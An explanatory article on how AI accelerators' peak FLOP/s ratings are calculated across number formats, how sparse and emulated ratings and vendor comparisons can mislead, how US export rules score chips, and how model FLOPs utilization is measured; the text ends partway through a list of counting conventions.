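# Hardware FLOP/s in AI: peak ratings, number formats and model FLOPs utilization

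## How a chip's peak FLOP/s rating is calculated in each number format

FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is the standard unit for the speed of an AI chip. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that a computer stores in its own version of scientific notation. Training a leading AI model takes tens to hundreds of yottaFLOPs, or at least 10^25 operations, according to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a paper from NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips. Training runs on accelerators, which are chips built for the matrix arithmetic of AI. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another kind.

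Chipmakers advertise accelerators by their peak rating, the FLOP/s a chip would reach if its arithmetic units were busy in every cycle at the rated clock speed. Outsiders use these ratings to estimate how much computation went into a model, and the US government uses them to decide which chips may be exported. A chip's peak rating depends on the number format. NVIDIA's H100, launched in 2022, is rated at 67 trillion operations per second in one format and nearly 2,000 trillion in another, so a FLOP/s figure means little without the number format.

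### FLOPs and FLOP/s

FLOPs, with a small s, is a count of operations, while FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs them. Dividing a job's FLOPs by a chip's FLOP/s gives the shortest time in which the chip could finish the job. Everyday usage blurs the distinction, and NVIDIA's documents use the capitalised "FLOPS" for both, so readers have to work out the meaning from context. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background* (2023), a guide for programmers, gives the number of "FLOPS" that a multiplication requires, while the company's specifications for its newest chip, Rubin, give speeds in "PFLOPS".

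Multiplying a matrix with M rows and K columns by one with K rows and N columns gives a product with M × N entries. Each entry is the sum of K products, found by multiplying the numbers in one row of the first matrix by the corresponding numbers in one column of the second. Each of these K steps takes one multiplication and one addition to a running total. Chips do both in a single instruction, the fused multiply-add, but by convention it counts as two operations, even in the first step, where the addition is only to zero. The whole product therefore takes M × N × K multiply-adds, or 2MNK FLOPs.

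Multiplying two square matrices with 8,192 rows each takes 2 × 8,192 × 8,192 × 8,192, or about 1.1 trillion, FLOPs. A chip with a peak rating of 989 teraFLOP/s (989 trillion operations per second) would need at least 1.1 milliseconds.

### The matrix unit and the peak formula

A GPU consists of many copies of one processor block, which NVIDIA calls a streaming multiprocessor. Each block contains general-purpose arithmetic units, which can handle any calculation, and a matrix unit, which can only multiply two small matrices and add the result to a third. NVIDIA calls its matrix units Tensor Cores and introduced them in the V100, where one instruction multiplied two 16 × 16 matrices. By the 2MNK rule, each such instruction performed 8,192 FLOPs.

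On the H100, each block does 4,096 FLOPs per cycle in its matrix unit with 16-bit numbers and 256 FLOPs per cycle outside it with 32-bit numbers, according to *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026). Matrix multiplication accounts for nearly all the arithmetic in AI. Pedersen and colleagues cite a share of 99.8% for one layer of a transformer, the design behind most language models. So the matrix unit's rate is the one that matters for AI, and makers quote that rate.

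The peak rating follows from three numbers:

peak FLOP/s = processor blocks × FLOPs per cycle per block × maximum clock speed

The H100 has 132 blocks, and its matrix units run at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second (1.83 GHz). At 4,096 floating-point operations per block per cycle, its peak is 132 × 4,096 × 1.83 billion, or 989 teraFLOP/s, which matches the published figure.

Errors in this calculation tend to come from the clock speed. Pedersen and colleagues explain that the H100's general-purpose units reach 1.98 GHz, but its matrix units have a lower maximum clock speed in all the formats that AI uses. Using 1.98 GHz in the formula therefore gives about 1,070 teraFLOP/s, which is 8% too high.

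The same formula works for the GB200, a module that joins two GPUs of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation to a central processor. Each GPU has 148 blocks that do 8,192 FLOPs per cycle at up to 2.062 GHz, which comes to 2,500 teraFLOP/s. NVIDIA hasn't published a separate clock speed for this GPU's matrix units, so Pedersen and colleagues used the general one, and the result matches the official rating. Most of the improvement over the H100 comes from each block doing twice as many FLOPs per cycle. The extra blocks add 12% and the faster clock adds 13%.

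### The number formats

The ratings of 989 and 2,500 teraFLOP/s above are for 16-bit numbers. A floating-point number has a sign bit, exponent bits and mantissa bits. In the decimal number 6.02 × 10^23, the exponent is 23 and the mantissa is 6.02; computers use powers of two instead of ten. The exponent bits determine the range, which is how large and how small the numbers can get, and the mantissa bits determine the precision, which is how close together neighbouring values are.

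**FP32** has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. Its largest value is about 3.4 × 10^38, and it is precise to about seven decimal digits, which is more than most neural network arithmetic needs.

**TF32** is a 19-bit format despite its name, with a sign bit, FP32's 8 exponent bits and only 10 mantissa bits. The "32" refers to how the numbers are stored in memory, as ordinary 32-bit values. The matrix unit drops the last 13 mantissa bits when it multiplies. Programs written for FP32 can use TF32 without changes, but it keeps about three significant digits instead of seven.

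**FP16** has the same 10 mantissa bits but only 5 exponent bits, so its largest value is 65,504 and it can't represent very small numbers. Many gradients (the corrections that training calculates for each of a model's parameters) are so small that FP16 rounds them to zero, so developers had to multiply all the gradients by a large constant beforehand and divide by it afterwards.

**BF16** uses 8 of its 16 bits for the exponent and 7 for the mantissa. It has the same range as FP32, so it needs no such trick, but it has only two to three decimal digits of precision, and rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%. Training tolerates low precision better than a narrow range, and BF16 has largely replaced FP16.

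**FP8** comes in two variants. E4M3 has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, and represents values up to 448 with a rounding error of up to about 6%. E5M2 has 5 exponent bits and 2 mantissa bits, and represents values up to 57,344 with a rounding error of up to about 11%. Early practice was to use E4M3 for the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and E5M2 for the gradients of the backward pass, which need more range. Newer chips let a block of 32 numbers share one scale factor, a multiplier that brings the whole block into the format's range. *Delta-Matching* (Tang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this makes E4M3 practical in both passes.

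**FP4** has 2 exponent bits and 1 mantissa bit. Ignoring sign, it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. A 5 must be rounded to 4 or 6, an error of 20%. Training in FP4 requires scale factors, which the two common versions, MXFP4 and NVFP4, handle differently. MXFP4 has one scale factor for every 32 numbers, and the factor must be a power of two. It can therefore be almost twice as large as it should be, which leaves the values 4 and 6 unused. NVFP4, NVIDIA's version, has one factor for every 16 numbers and stores it in E4M3, which can represent values between powers of two. It also has an FP32 factor for the whole matrix. Including the block factors, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 takes 4.5.

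These names describe the numbers that go into a multiplication. The sums usually have a wider format. If a chip kept its running total in BF16 and added 1 repeatedly, the total would stop at 256, because the next BF16 number is 258 and 257 rounds down to 256. The dot products in a large model have thousands of terms, so matrix units generally add them in FP32 or something close to it, even when the inputs have only 4 bits.

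Sums outside the matrix unit need the same care. While training Nemotron 3 Ultra, a language model with 550 billion parameters, NVIDIA's engineers switched the running sums of gradients for the model's last layer from FP32 to BF16 to speed up communication between chips. About 8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) into training, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts its training text, began to rise when it should have been falling. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) traces the failure to two auxiliary parts of the model whose gradients carried a weight of only 0.05 each. These gradients were so small next to the main ones that the BF16 sums lost them. Training recovered after the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and restored the FP32 sums.

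### Dense ratings compared

Narrower formats are faster for two reasons. First, the circuit that multiplies two mantissas grows roughly with the square of their length, so a chip can fit many small multipliers in the space of one large one. Second, the wiring that feeds the multipliers carries a fixed number of bits per cycle, so halving the bits in each number doubles how many numbers arrive. The wiring seems to set the usual pattern, in which halving the bits doubles the rate. TF32 and FP16 have mantissas of equal length and need multipliers of the same size, but TF32 runs at half the speed, which is consistent with each TF32 number taking up 32 bits in storage, twice as many as FP16.

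The table gives dense ratings in teraFLOP/s for one GPU. Dense ratings count only operations that the chip carries out; makers also advertise higher sparse ratings, which also count operations the chip skips. The H100 and GB200 rows follow from the formula and the ratios between formats that Pedersen and colleagues give. The A100, the H100's predecessor, has 108 blocks that do 2,048 FLOPs per cycle in 16-bit formats at 1.41 GHz. The Rubin figures come from NVIDIA's product page.

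| Format | Exponent / mantissa bits | A100 | H100 | GB200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 (general-purpose units) | 8 / 23 | 19.5 | 67 | 78 | 130 |
| TF32 | 8 / 10 | 156 | 495 | 1,250 | 2,000 |
| BF16 | 8 / 7 | 312 | 989 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| FP16 | 5 / 10 | 312 | 989 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| FP8 | 4 / 3 or 5 / 2 | none | 1,979 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| FP4 | 2 / 1 | none | none | 10,000 | 35,000 |

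Up to and including the GB200, each halving of the bits doubles the rate within the matrix unit. On the GB300, an upgraded Blackwell module, FP4 instead runs at three times the FP8 rate, according to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*. Rubin departs further from the pattern, with a rating of 4 petaFLOP/s in BF16 and 17.5 in FP8, more than four times as much for half the bits. Compared with the GB200, it is 3.5 times as fast in FP8 and FP4 but only 1.6 times as fast in BF16. NVIDIA apparently devoted most of the new chip's extra capacity to the narrow formats, so a developer who stays with BF16 gets little of it.

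According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), multiplying FP4 numbers by FP8 numbers has the same peak rate on existing chips as multiplying FP8 by FP8, although future hardware could in theory make the FP4-by-FP8 multiplication a third more efficient. For now, the peak rate for a multiplication that mixes formats is therefore the rate for the wider format.

### Which formats large training runs use

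An FP4 rating of 35 petaFLOP/s is of no use to a developer whose model fails to learn in FP4. For most of the past few years, the relevant rating has been BF16's. In *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), the research group Epoch AI searched technical reports and code for the number formats used to train 837 notable models. FP16 and BF16 each took about three years to reach half of new models and up to five to become the default. If FP8 followed the same pattern, it would become standard around 2028. However, Epoch AI could identify the format for only 272 of the models, and the evidence is thin for many prominent recent developers because they publish little about their training. When Epoch AI converts training compute into cost, it assumes the dense BF16 rating unless the developer has specifically reported using FP8.

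In 2025, NVIDIA called FP8 training widely adopted, but *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) still treats BF16 as standard and FP8 as a more aggressive choice that risks making training unstable. FP8 does work at large scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, which *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) describes as the first successful FP8 training at that size. Ling-1T, another large Chinese model, was later trained in FP8 too. DeepSeek again used an FP8 training framework for its 2026 model V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters.

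Training in FP8 instead of BF16 reduces model quality only slightly. *Puro-2B* (2026) compared the two at five small model sizes and found that FP8 raised the loss by between 0.0031 and 0.0039. It estimated that a BF16 run with 2% less compute would do equally well. That penalty is small compared with the doubling of the peak rate, but only 72% of the computation ran in FP8. The rest, including the core of attention (the step in which a model weighs each token against the others), stayed in wider formats.

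Attention has been the hard part of training in FP8. When Tang and colleagues trained a 1.67-billion-parameter model with its attention switched to FP8, the loss on held-out text ended at 1.90, against 1.42 with BF16 attention. They traced the higher loss to a shortcut in the backward pass. A correction should make the gradients in each row of the attention calculation add up to zero, but the shortcut computes it from a forward-pass result whose rounding errors no longer match, leaving a remainder that builds up over many training steps. Recalculating the correction without the shortcut removed the problem at every scale they tested, up to 5.29 billion parameters. Their smallest model, with 569 million parameters, had shown only a modest gap under the faulty method, so a developer who tested FP8 attention only at that size could easily have concluded that it was fine.

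Training in four bits is harder still. In 2025 NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and compared it with the same model trained in FP8. The FP4 model's loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the FP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%, though the FP4 model did worse on programming (56.7% against 59.5%). *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* attributes the result to several precautions. One is stochastic rounding of gradients, which turns a 4.5 into a 4 with 75% probability and into a 6 otherwise, so that the errors average out. Another is keeping some layers in higher precision, because training diverged (the loss rose and did not come back down) when every layer ran in FP4.

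Better recipes have narrowed the gap but still need those exceptions. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, 2026) combined the best published techniques and trained two models on 1 trillion tokens each, keeping the last 15% of each network in BF16. The final loss was within 1.2% of BF16 for the 8-billion-parameter model and within 0.81% for the 30-billion-parameter one. When they put the whole 8-billion-parameter model into FP4, it diverged after 300 billion tokens. The ranking of the recipes also took well over 150 billion tokens to settle, and weaker ones often looked better at first. As with FP8 attention, short trials are weak evidence of whether a format will work in a long run.

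NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, pretrained in NVFP4 on 20 trillion tokens, is the longest and largest test so far. To measure FP4's effect on loss, the engineers took copies of the model at three points, switched them to BF16 and trained them on another 74 billion tokens. On average the FP4 model's loss was less than 0.4% higher. This gap is smaller than the 0.81% and 1.2% above, but Agrusa and colleagues made a stricter comparison, against models trained in BF16 from the start. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* also describes a second divergence, at around 16 trillion tokens, whose cause NVIDIA never found. Switching to BF16 did not stop it, which is evidence against FP4 as the cause, although the BF16 copy started from a model already trained in FP4. The engineers got past the divergence by lowering the learning rate early, and they cut the planned length of the run.

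Even here, the last 15% of the layers, the attention layers and several other components stayed in formats wider than FP4. Attempts to use FP4 in attention itself have gone badly. In *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), runs with one attention step in MXFP4 began to differ from their FP8 counterparts after about 0.1 billion tokens and later became unstable, while the FP8 version was stable for 55 billion tokens. In a separate comparison, a model with FP8 in that step and FP4 in other layers ended with a loss almost 4% higher than with BF16, a much wider gap than in NVIDIA's runs.

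Several other models use FP4 to store weights but not to multiply them, so the FP8 or BF16 rating is still the one to use for their training runs. DeepSeek introduced FP4 for V4 only after pretraining, for the weights of the model's "experts", sub-networks that each process only some of the tokens. During this later training, the system rounds the expert weights to FP4 so that the model adapts to the rounding used in deployment, then converts them back to FP8 before multiplying. The multiplications therefore run at FP8 speed. The Chinese company Moonshot also adopted MXFP4 for the expert weights of Kimi K3 after pretraining, according to Tang and colleagues.

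## Sparsity and other ways that rated figures mislead

The ratings in the table above are dense, but NVIDIA's datasheets often show the larger sparse rating, which also counts skipped multiplications by zero. For the H100 in BF16, the dense rating is 989 teraFLOP/s and the sparse rating is 1,979. Mistaking the sparse rating for the dense one is easy to miss because 1,979 is also the H100's dense rating in FP8.

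### How 2:4 sparsity doubles a rating

The weights of a neural network are the learned numbers in its matrices, and many of them are close to zero. In 2:4 structured sparsity, a developer sets two of every four neighbouring weights to zero, usually the two closest to zero. If the four weights are 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.7, the developer keeps 0.9 and −0.7. The chip stores those two values, each with a 2-bit index for its position in the group.

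To multiply the group by four inputs, the matrix unit uses the indices to select the first and fourth inputs. This takes two multiply-adds instead of four, so the unit can process up to twice as many weights per cycle. The datasheet rating includes all four multiply-adds, so it doubles even though the arithmetic units do no more work. The fixed pattern ensures that every group needs the same number of multipliers. If the zeros fell at random, some multipliers would sit idle while others were overloaded.

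*Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) lists some limits on the method. Only one of the two matrices can be sparse, and the groups of four must lie along the dimension the multiplication sums over. The speedup applies only to the multiplication, not to choosing and packing the values to keep. Developers can prepare weights once in advance, but activations (the intermediate results a model computes from its input) change with each input, so the chip has to pack them while the model runs.

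Measured speedups are usually less than twofold. *SpenseGPT* (2026) timed the multiplications of a 32-billion-parameter model on a B200, a Blackwell GPU. The sparse version was up to twice as fast as the dense one with large input batches, but sometimes slower with small ones. Qin added 2:4 sparsity to FP8 multiplications on three NVIDIA GPUs and measured typical speedups of 1.33 to 1.65 times.

### Whether developers use it

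Few developers serve models this way. vLLM and LLM Compressor, two widely used open-source programs for running and compressing language models, dropped support for 2:4 sparsity in 2026 because few users relied on it, according to Qin.

Qin's measurements help explain the lack of demand. A developer who wants to double the peak rate of a 16-bit model can either add 2:4 sparsity or switch to FP8. On the H100, sparse 16-bit multiplications ran at about 74% of the speed of dense FP8 ones, and their error was five to sixteen times as large across the two 8-billion-parameter models in the study. Using more bits reduces rounding error but not the error from deleting weights. For normally distributed numbers, deleting the smallest two of every four causes an error of 36%, compared with 0.6% for rounding all of them to 8-bit integers. The doubled rating brought no gain in vLLM, where a sparse BF16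 model processed 40,700 prompt tokens per second on an H100 and its dense counterpart 41,400.

The case for 2:4 sparsity is better once a developer already uses the narrowest format the chip supports. A sparse FP8 version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B processed prompts 27% faster than the dense FP8 version and did about as well on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. However, the sparse model had been retrained on 13 billion tokens. Without retraining, sparsity cut the FP8 model's GSM8K accuracy from 55% to 3%.

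Qin also tried retraining on 1 billion tokens. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, was nearly the same as after the longer retraining, but GSM8K accuracy reached only 31%. A developer who checked only perplexity would have thought the model had recovered.

Blackwell's sparse FP4 mode reduces accuracy more because it removes weights in pairs, keeping two of the four adjacent pairs in every eight weights. After the same 1-billion-token retraining, the sparse model scored 13% on GSM8K, compared with 46% for the dense FP4 model. Longer retraining might close the gap, as it did for FP8, but Qin found no existing model retrained for the paired pattern.

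Training with 2:4 sparsity is still a research topic. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) applies it to the feed-forward layers, which take a larger share of the arithmetic in larger models, and combines sparse and dense training steps to match the accuracy of dense training. Such a run would still do part of its work at the dense rate. NVIDIA uses dense figures for Rubin's training ratings, and the dense rating is the sensible default for any training run whose developer hasn't reported using sparsity.

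### Why halving the headline figure can fail

For several generations, the sparse rating was twice the dense one, so halving the headline figure became a convenient way to get the dense rating. This doesn't work for Rubin, which NVIDIA rates at 50 petaFLOP/s for FP4 inference (running a finished model) and 35 for FP4 training. NVIDIA's footnotes label the first figure as sparse and the second as dense. Halving 50 gives 25, which is 29% below the dense rating.

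The GB300's sparse FP4 rating is also less than twice its dense rating. NVIDIA lists 1,440 and 1,080 petaFLOP/s in FP4 for a rack of 72 GPUs, or 20 and 15 per GPU, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* confirms that 15 is the dense figure. NVIDIA raised the dense FP4 rate by half over the GB200's and left the sparse rate unchanged.

NVIDIA's product pages also differ in which ratings they give. The GB200 page gives both sparse and dense ratings for FP4 but only the sparse rating for BF16, which is 10 petaFLOP/s for a module with two GPUs. The Rubin page gives only the dense BF16 rating, which is 8 petaFLOP/s for two GPUs. Comparing these two BF16 figures directly makes Rubin look 20% slower than Blackwell, although its dense rating is 60% higher.

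### Adaptive compression and the claim of a fivefold gain

NVIDIA attributes Rubin's rating of 50 petaFLOP/s to "adaptive compression". *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, a post by Aubrey, the company's director of technical marketing, describes this only as a hardware feature that speeds up NVFP4 while preserving accuracy. A more detailed technical post that NVIDIA published in July 2026 shows that the method relies on 2:4 sparsity, which the chip creates while the model is running.

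The post uses attention as its example. The chip first calculates a score for each pair of tokens with a dense multiplication. As it loads the scores for the next step, it packs them into 2:4 form and records the positions of the ones it keeps. Softmax, the step that turns scores into proportions, then processes half as many values, and the multiplication after it can use the sparse path. The result is dense, so the rest of the model needs no changes.

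At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, NVIDIA said the chip can also skip near-zero values in the feed-forward layers and in the other multiplications around attention, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Users turn the feature on with a software flag, and NVIDIA said most models need no retraining. Its slides showed sparse and dense versions of a model getting similar benchmark scores.

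If that holds up, it removes the main drawback of earlier 2:4 sparsity, but the accuracy results are NVIDIA's own. Qin tested a similar idea on older chips by keeping the two largest of every four attention scores. Compared with low-precision formats, this sometimes improved perplexity and retrieval from long texts, but it never significantly improved mathematical reasoning. Choosing and packing the scores also took so long that the multiplication ran at about half the dense speed. Rubin's dedicated hardware should reduce that overhead. NVIDIA's descriptions don't explain why the sparse rating is 43% above the dense one rather than 100%.

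NVIDIA also claims that Rubin has up to five times Blackwell's inference performance. Aubrey's table lists 50 petaFLOP/s for Rubin and 10 for Blackwell. NVIDIA's GB200 page lists 40 petaFLOP/s sparse and 20 dense for two Blackwell GPUs, or 20 and 10 each. NVIDIA therefore divided Rubin's sparse rating by Blackwell's dense one. SiliconANGLE (2026) repeated the 50 and the 10 without mentioning that one is sparse and the other dense.

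The table below compares single GPUs on equal terms, with ratings in petaFLOP/s.

| | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin | Rubin ÷ GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4, sparse | 20 | 20 | 50 | 2.5 |
| FP4, dense | 10 | 15 | 35 | 3.5 |
| FP8, dense | 5 | 5 | 17.5 | 3.5 |
| BF16, dense | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 8 | 8 | 19.2 | 2.4 |

NVIDIA's comparison has some merit. Hardly anyone could use Blackwell's sparse FP4 mode without ruining the model's output, so the practical limit was 10 petaFLOP/s, and if Rubin's sparsity works without retraining, 50 may be usable. But that limit still applies only to multiplications that take the sparse path, and much of inference depends on memory bandwidth instead. In its July post, NVIDIA calls text generation "fundamentally memory subsystem bound". Rubin's memory bandwidth is 2.4 times the GB200's according to the product page, or about 2.8 times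 using the figure in that post.

### Ratings reached by emulation

Sparse ratings count work that the chip skips. Emulated ratings can also mislead, because they give a speed for a wide format that the matrix unit doesn't handle directly. The chip splits each wide number into narrower pieces, multiplies the pieces and adds up the results. If a = a₁ + a₂ and b = b₁ + b₂, then ab = a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₂b₂, so one wide multiplication becomes four narrow ones. This can still be faster than using the chip's few wide arithmetic units, because the matrix unit is much faster at narrow formats.

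Aubrey gives these figures in teraFLOP/s, where "vector" refers to the general-purpose units and an asterisk marks a rating reached by emulation:

| | Hopper (H100 generation) | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 vector | 67 | 80 | 130 |
| FP32 matrix | 67 | 227* | 400* |
| FP64 vector | 34 | 40 | 33 |
| FP64 matrix | 67 | 150* | 200* |

Rubin's rated speed for matrix multiplication in FP64, the 64-bit format that most scientific simulations use, is three times Hopper's, but its general-purpose FP64 units are slightly slower. The matrix figure relies on emulation, which speeds up only matrix multiplication, so a simulation that does mostly other arithmetic gains little from it. NVIDIA argues that memory speed limits such programs anyway and that more FP64 units would sit idle.

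### AI exaflops and supercomputers

Rated figures mislead even more when companies compare AI systems with scientific supercomputers. In April 2025, Google's *Ironwood* (2025) announced a TPU pod of 9,216 chips with 42.5 exaFLOP/s and said this was "more than 24x" the computing power of El Capitan, then the world's largest supercomputer, at 1.7 exaFLOP/s. DatacenterDynamics' *Google unveils seventh generation TPU, Ironwood* (2025) pointed out that the two figures use different number formats, FP8 for Google's and FP64 for El Capitan's. Google's figure is also a theoretical peak, while El Capitan's is a measured result from Linpack, the benchmark used to rank supercomputers.

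When both machines are rated in the same format, either FP8 or 16-bit, El Capitan's peak is about twice the pod's. TechRadar's *Google says that its AI behemoth is 24x faster* reports that Timothy Prickett Morgan of the technology site The Next Platform put El Capitan's FP8 peak at 87.36 exaFLOP/s. In 16-bit formats, El Capitan's peak is 43.68 exaFLOP/s, and The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* (2025) gives the pod's as 21.26 exaFLOP/s.

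NVIDIA advertises 2 zettaFLOP/s (2,000 exaFLOP/s) of FP4 inference for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, a figure that assumes sparsity. The same site has 160 exaFLOP/s in dense BF16. Its FP64 units provide about 1.3 exaFLOP/s (40,000 GPUs at 33 teraFLOP/s each), which is less than El Capitan's Linpack result. Emulation would raise the FP64 figure to 8 exaFLOP/s, but only for matrix multiplication.

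### How US export rules count FLOP/s

Export controls need one number per chip, so the US government had to choose between all these ratings. Its measure is total processing performance (TPP), which the technical notes in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) define as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-adds per second. Doubling it gives the usual datasheet figure, so TPP is the rating in teraFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits. A chip with 300 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. A chip's TPP is the total for all its processing units.

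The notes also require exporters to use the dense rating for a chip that supports both sparse and dense multiplication. The bit length is that of the wider of the two numbers being multiplied, even if the running total is wider. If a chip supports several formats, the exporter must use the one that gives the highest score.

Multiplying speed by bit length gives the same score in every format as long as halving the bits doubles the speed. The GB200, for example, scores 40,000 in BF16, FP8 and FP4. Rubin scores 64,000 in BF16 but 140,000 in FP8 and FP4, so the highest score counts. Otherwise, a maker could lower a chip's score by choosing a very slow format. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists Rubin at 250 trillion operations per second for 8-bit integers, a seventieth of its FP8 rate, which would give a score of 2,000.

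In January 2026, the US government stopped presuming that it would deny licences to export certain chips to China and Macau, and began to review applications case by case. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second to qualify for this review. The rule lists AMD's MI325X and NVIDIA's H200 as examples of chips that qualify. The H200 has the same peak ratings as the H100 but more memory.

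| Chip and format | Dense teraFLOP/s × bits | TPP | Below 21,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200, BF16 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | yes |
| MI325X, BF16 | 1,300 × 16 | 20,800 | yes |
| GB200, BF16 | 2,500 × 16 | 40,000 | no |
| Rubin, BF16 | 4,000 × 16 | 64,000 | no |
| Rubin, FP8 | 17,500 × 8 | 140,000 | no |

The MI325X passes by only 1%. If the rule used sparse ratings, the H200 would score 31,664 and fail. Rubin is far over the limit in either format, but if the limit were 100,000, the choice of format would determine whether it passed.

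A score built on peak ratings doesn't measure how fast a chip can read its memory, which often matters more for generating text. To produce one token for one user, a chip has to read every weight that the token uses and do about two operations with each. A GPU in the GB200 reads 8 terabytes per second, or 8 trillion weights if each takes one byte. Using those weights takes only 16 teraFLOP/s of arithmetic, 0.3% of the GPU's dense FP8 rating. Serving many users together raises this share, because the chip can use each weight it reads for all of them. For a single user, a chip with half the TPP and the same memory would be just as fast.

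This is probably why the January rule limits memory bandwidth as well, although the bureau doesn't give a reason. TPP also leaves out the connections between chips, which affect how well thousands of chips work together. Applicants have to report the speed of these connections, but the rule sets no maximum.

The 2023 definition relies on the highest rate that the manufacturer advertises. Under the 2026 rule, an independent US laboratory must confirm the chip's TPP and memory bandwidth, among other specifications, before export. The rule also caps the total TPP of each chip model shipped to China and Macau at half the total shipped to US customers. It took effect on January 15, 2026 as a final rule with no expiry date.

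## Model FLOPs utilization and hardware FLOPs utilization

A peak rating is an upper limit, and real training runs stay well below it. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) and hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU) are the usual measures of how close a run comes. Both divide the run's actual rate by the combined peak rating of its chips:

MFU = model FLOPs per second ÷ peak FLOP/s

HFU = hardware FLOPs per second ÷ peak FLOP/s

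Model FLOPs are the operations that one forward and one backward pass of the model require, however the developer implements them. Hardware FLOPs are the operations the chips carry out, including any they repeat. A run whose chips repeat a lot of work can therefore have a high HFU and a much lower MFU.

### Why Google introduced MFU

The main reason chips repeat work is to save memory. The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for how much. For a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the total is about 275 gigabytes for one sequence of 2,048 tokens. The A100s used in the paper had 80 gigabytes each.

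Developers spread the model over many chips, but this often doesn't save enough memory. They can also use full activation recomputation, which stores only the input to each layer (about 5 gigabytes in this example) and recomputes the layer's other activations when the backward pass reaches it. The recomputation adds roughly one extra forward pass to every training step but doesn't improve the model.

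Google introduced MFU in its 2022 paper on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, so that recomputation would not count as progress. Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* explains that MFU "translates directly into end-to-end training speed" because it excludes recomputation. According to *Performance metrics* from MaxText, Google's open-source training software, MFU equals the shortest possible time for a training step divided by the measured time, so a run with 25% MFU takes four times as long as it would at the chips' peak. HFU does not indicate training speed in this way, because a developer can keep it high by making the chips repeat more work.

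PaLM's MFU was 46.2% and its HFU was 57.8%, on 6,144 TPU v4 chips. The two figures are easy to confuse because they appear in different places. Narang and Chowdhery (2022) gave only the HFU in the blog post announcing the model, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, and called it the highest yet for a language model at that scale. The benchmarking paper gives only the MFU, rounded to 46%, next to MFUs of 21% for GPT-3, 32% for DeepMind's Gopher and 30% for Megatron-Turing NLG. Comparing PaLM's 57.8% with those three would greatly exaggerate its lead. Even the 46% isn't quite comparable, as Google notes, because PaLM ran its attention and feed-forward layers in parallel, unlike standard models.

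### FLOPs per token

To calculate MFU, a developer needs the number of model FLOPs. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, give the usual approximation for a transformer:

FLOPs per training token = 6N + 12LHQT

N is the number of parameters and L is the number of layers. Each layer has H attention heads, which are copies of the attention step that run in parallel. Each head works with vectors of length Q, and T is the number of tokens in a sequence.

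The 6 is the sum of 2 FLOPs per parameter per token in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. The forward pass uses each parameter in one multiply-add per token, which counts as 2 FLOPs. For each matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass needs two of the same size. One computes the gradients for the layer's weights, and the other computes the gradients for its inputs, which are passed back to the previous layer.

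The 12LHQT term covers the FLOPs for attention, which don't depend on the number of parameters because attention multiplies activations by other activations. For each token, a head compares one vector of length Q with the vectors of T tokens, which takes 2QT FLOPs. It then adds up T more vectors, weighted by the results, which takes another 2QT. That makes 4QT in the forward pass, or 12QT including the backward pass, for each of the H heads in each of the L layers.

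In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so N must be the number of active parameters. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, the Allen Institute for AI (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reports stable training speeds for models with up to 1.2 trillion parameters. The largest has 58 billion active parameters and reached an MFU of 38.1%. Using all 1.2 trillion parameters in the formula would give about 780%.

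Developers also disagree about details:

- **Embeddings.** The input embedding is a table in which the model looks up each token, so it takes no multiplications. Ding, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *CCL-Bench 1.0*, a benchmark for AI infrastructure, subtract the embedding parameters from N.
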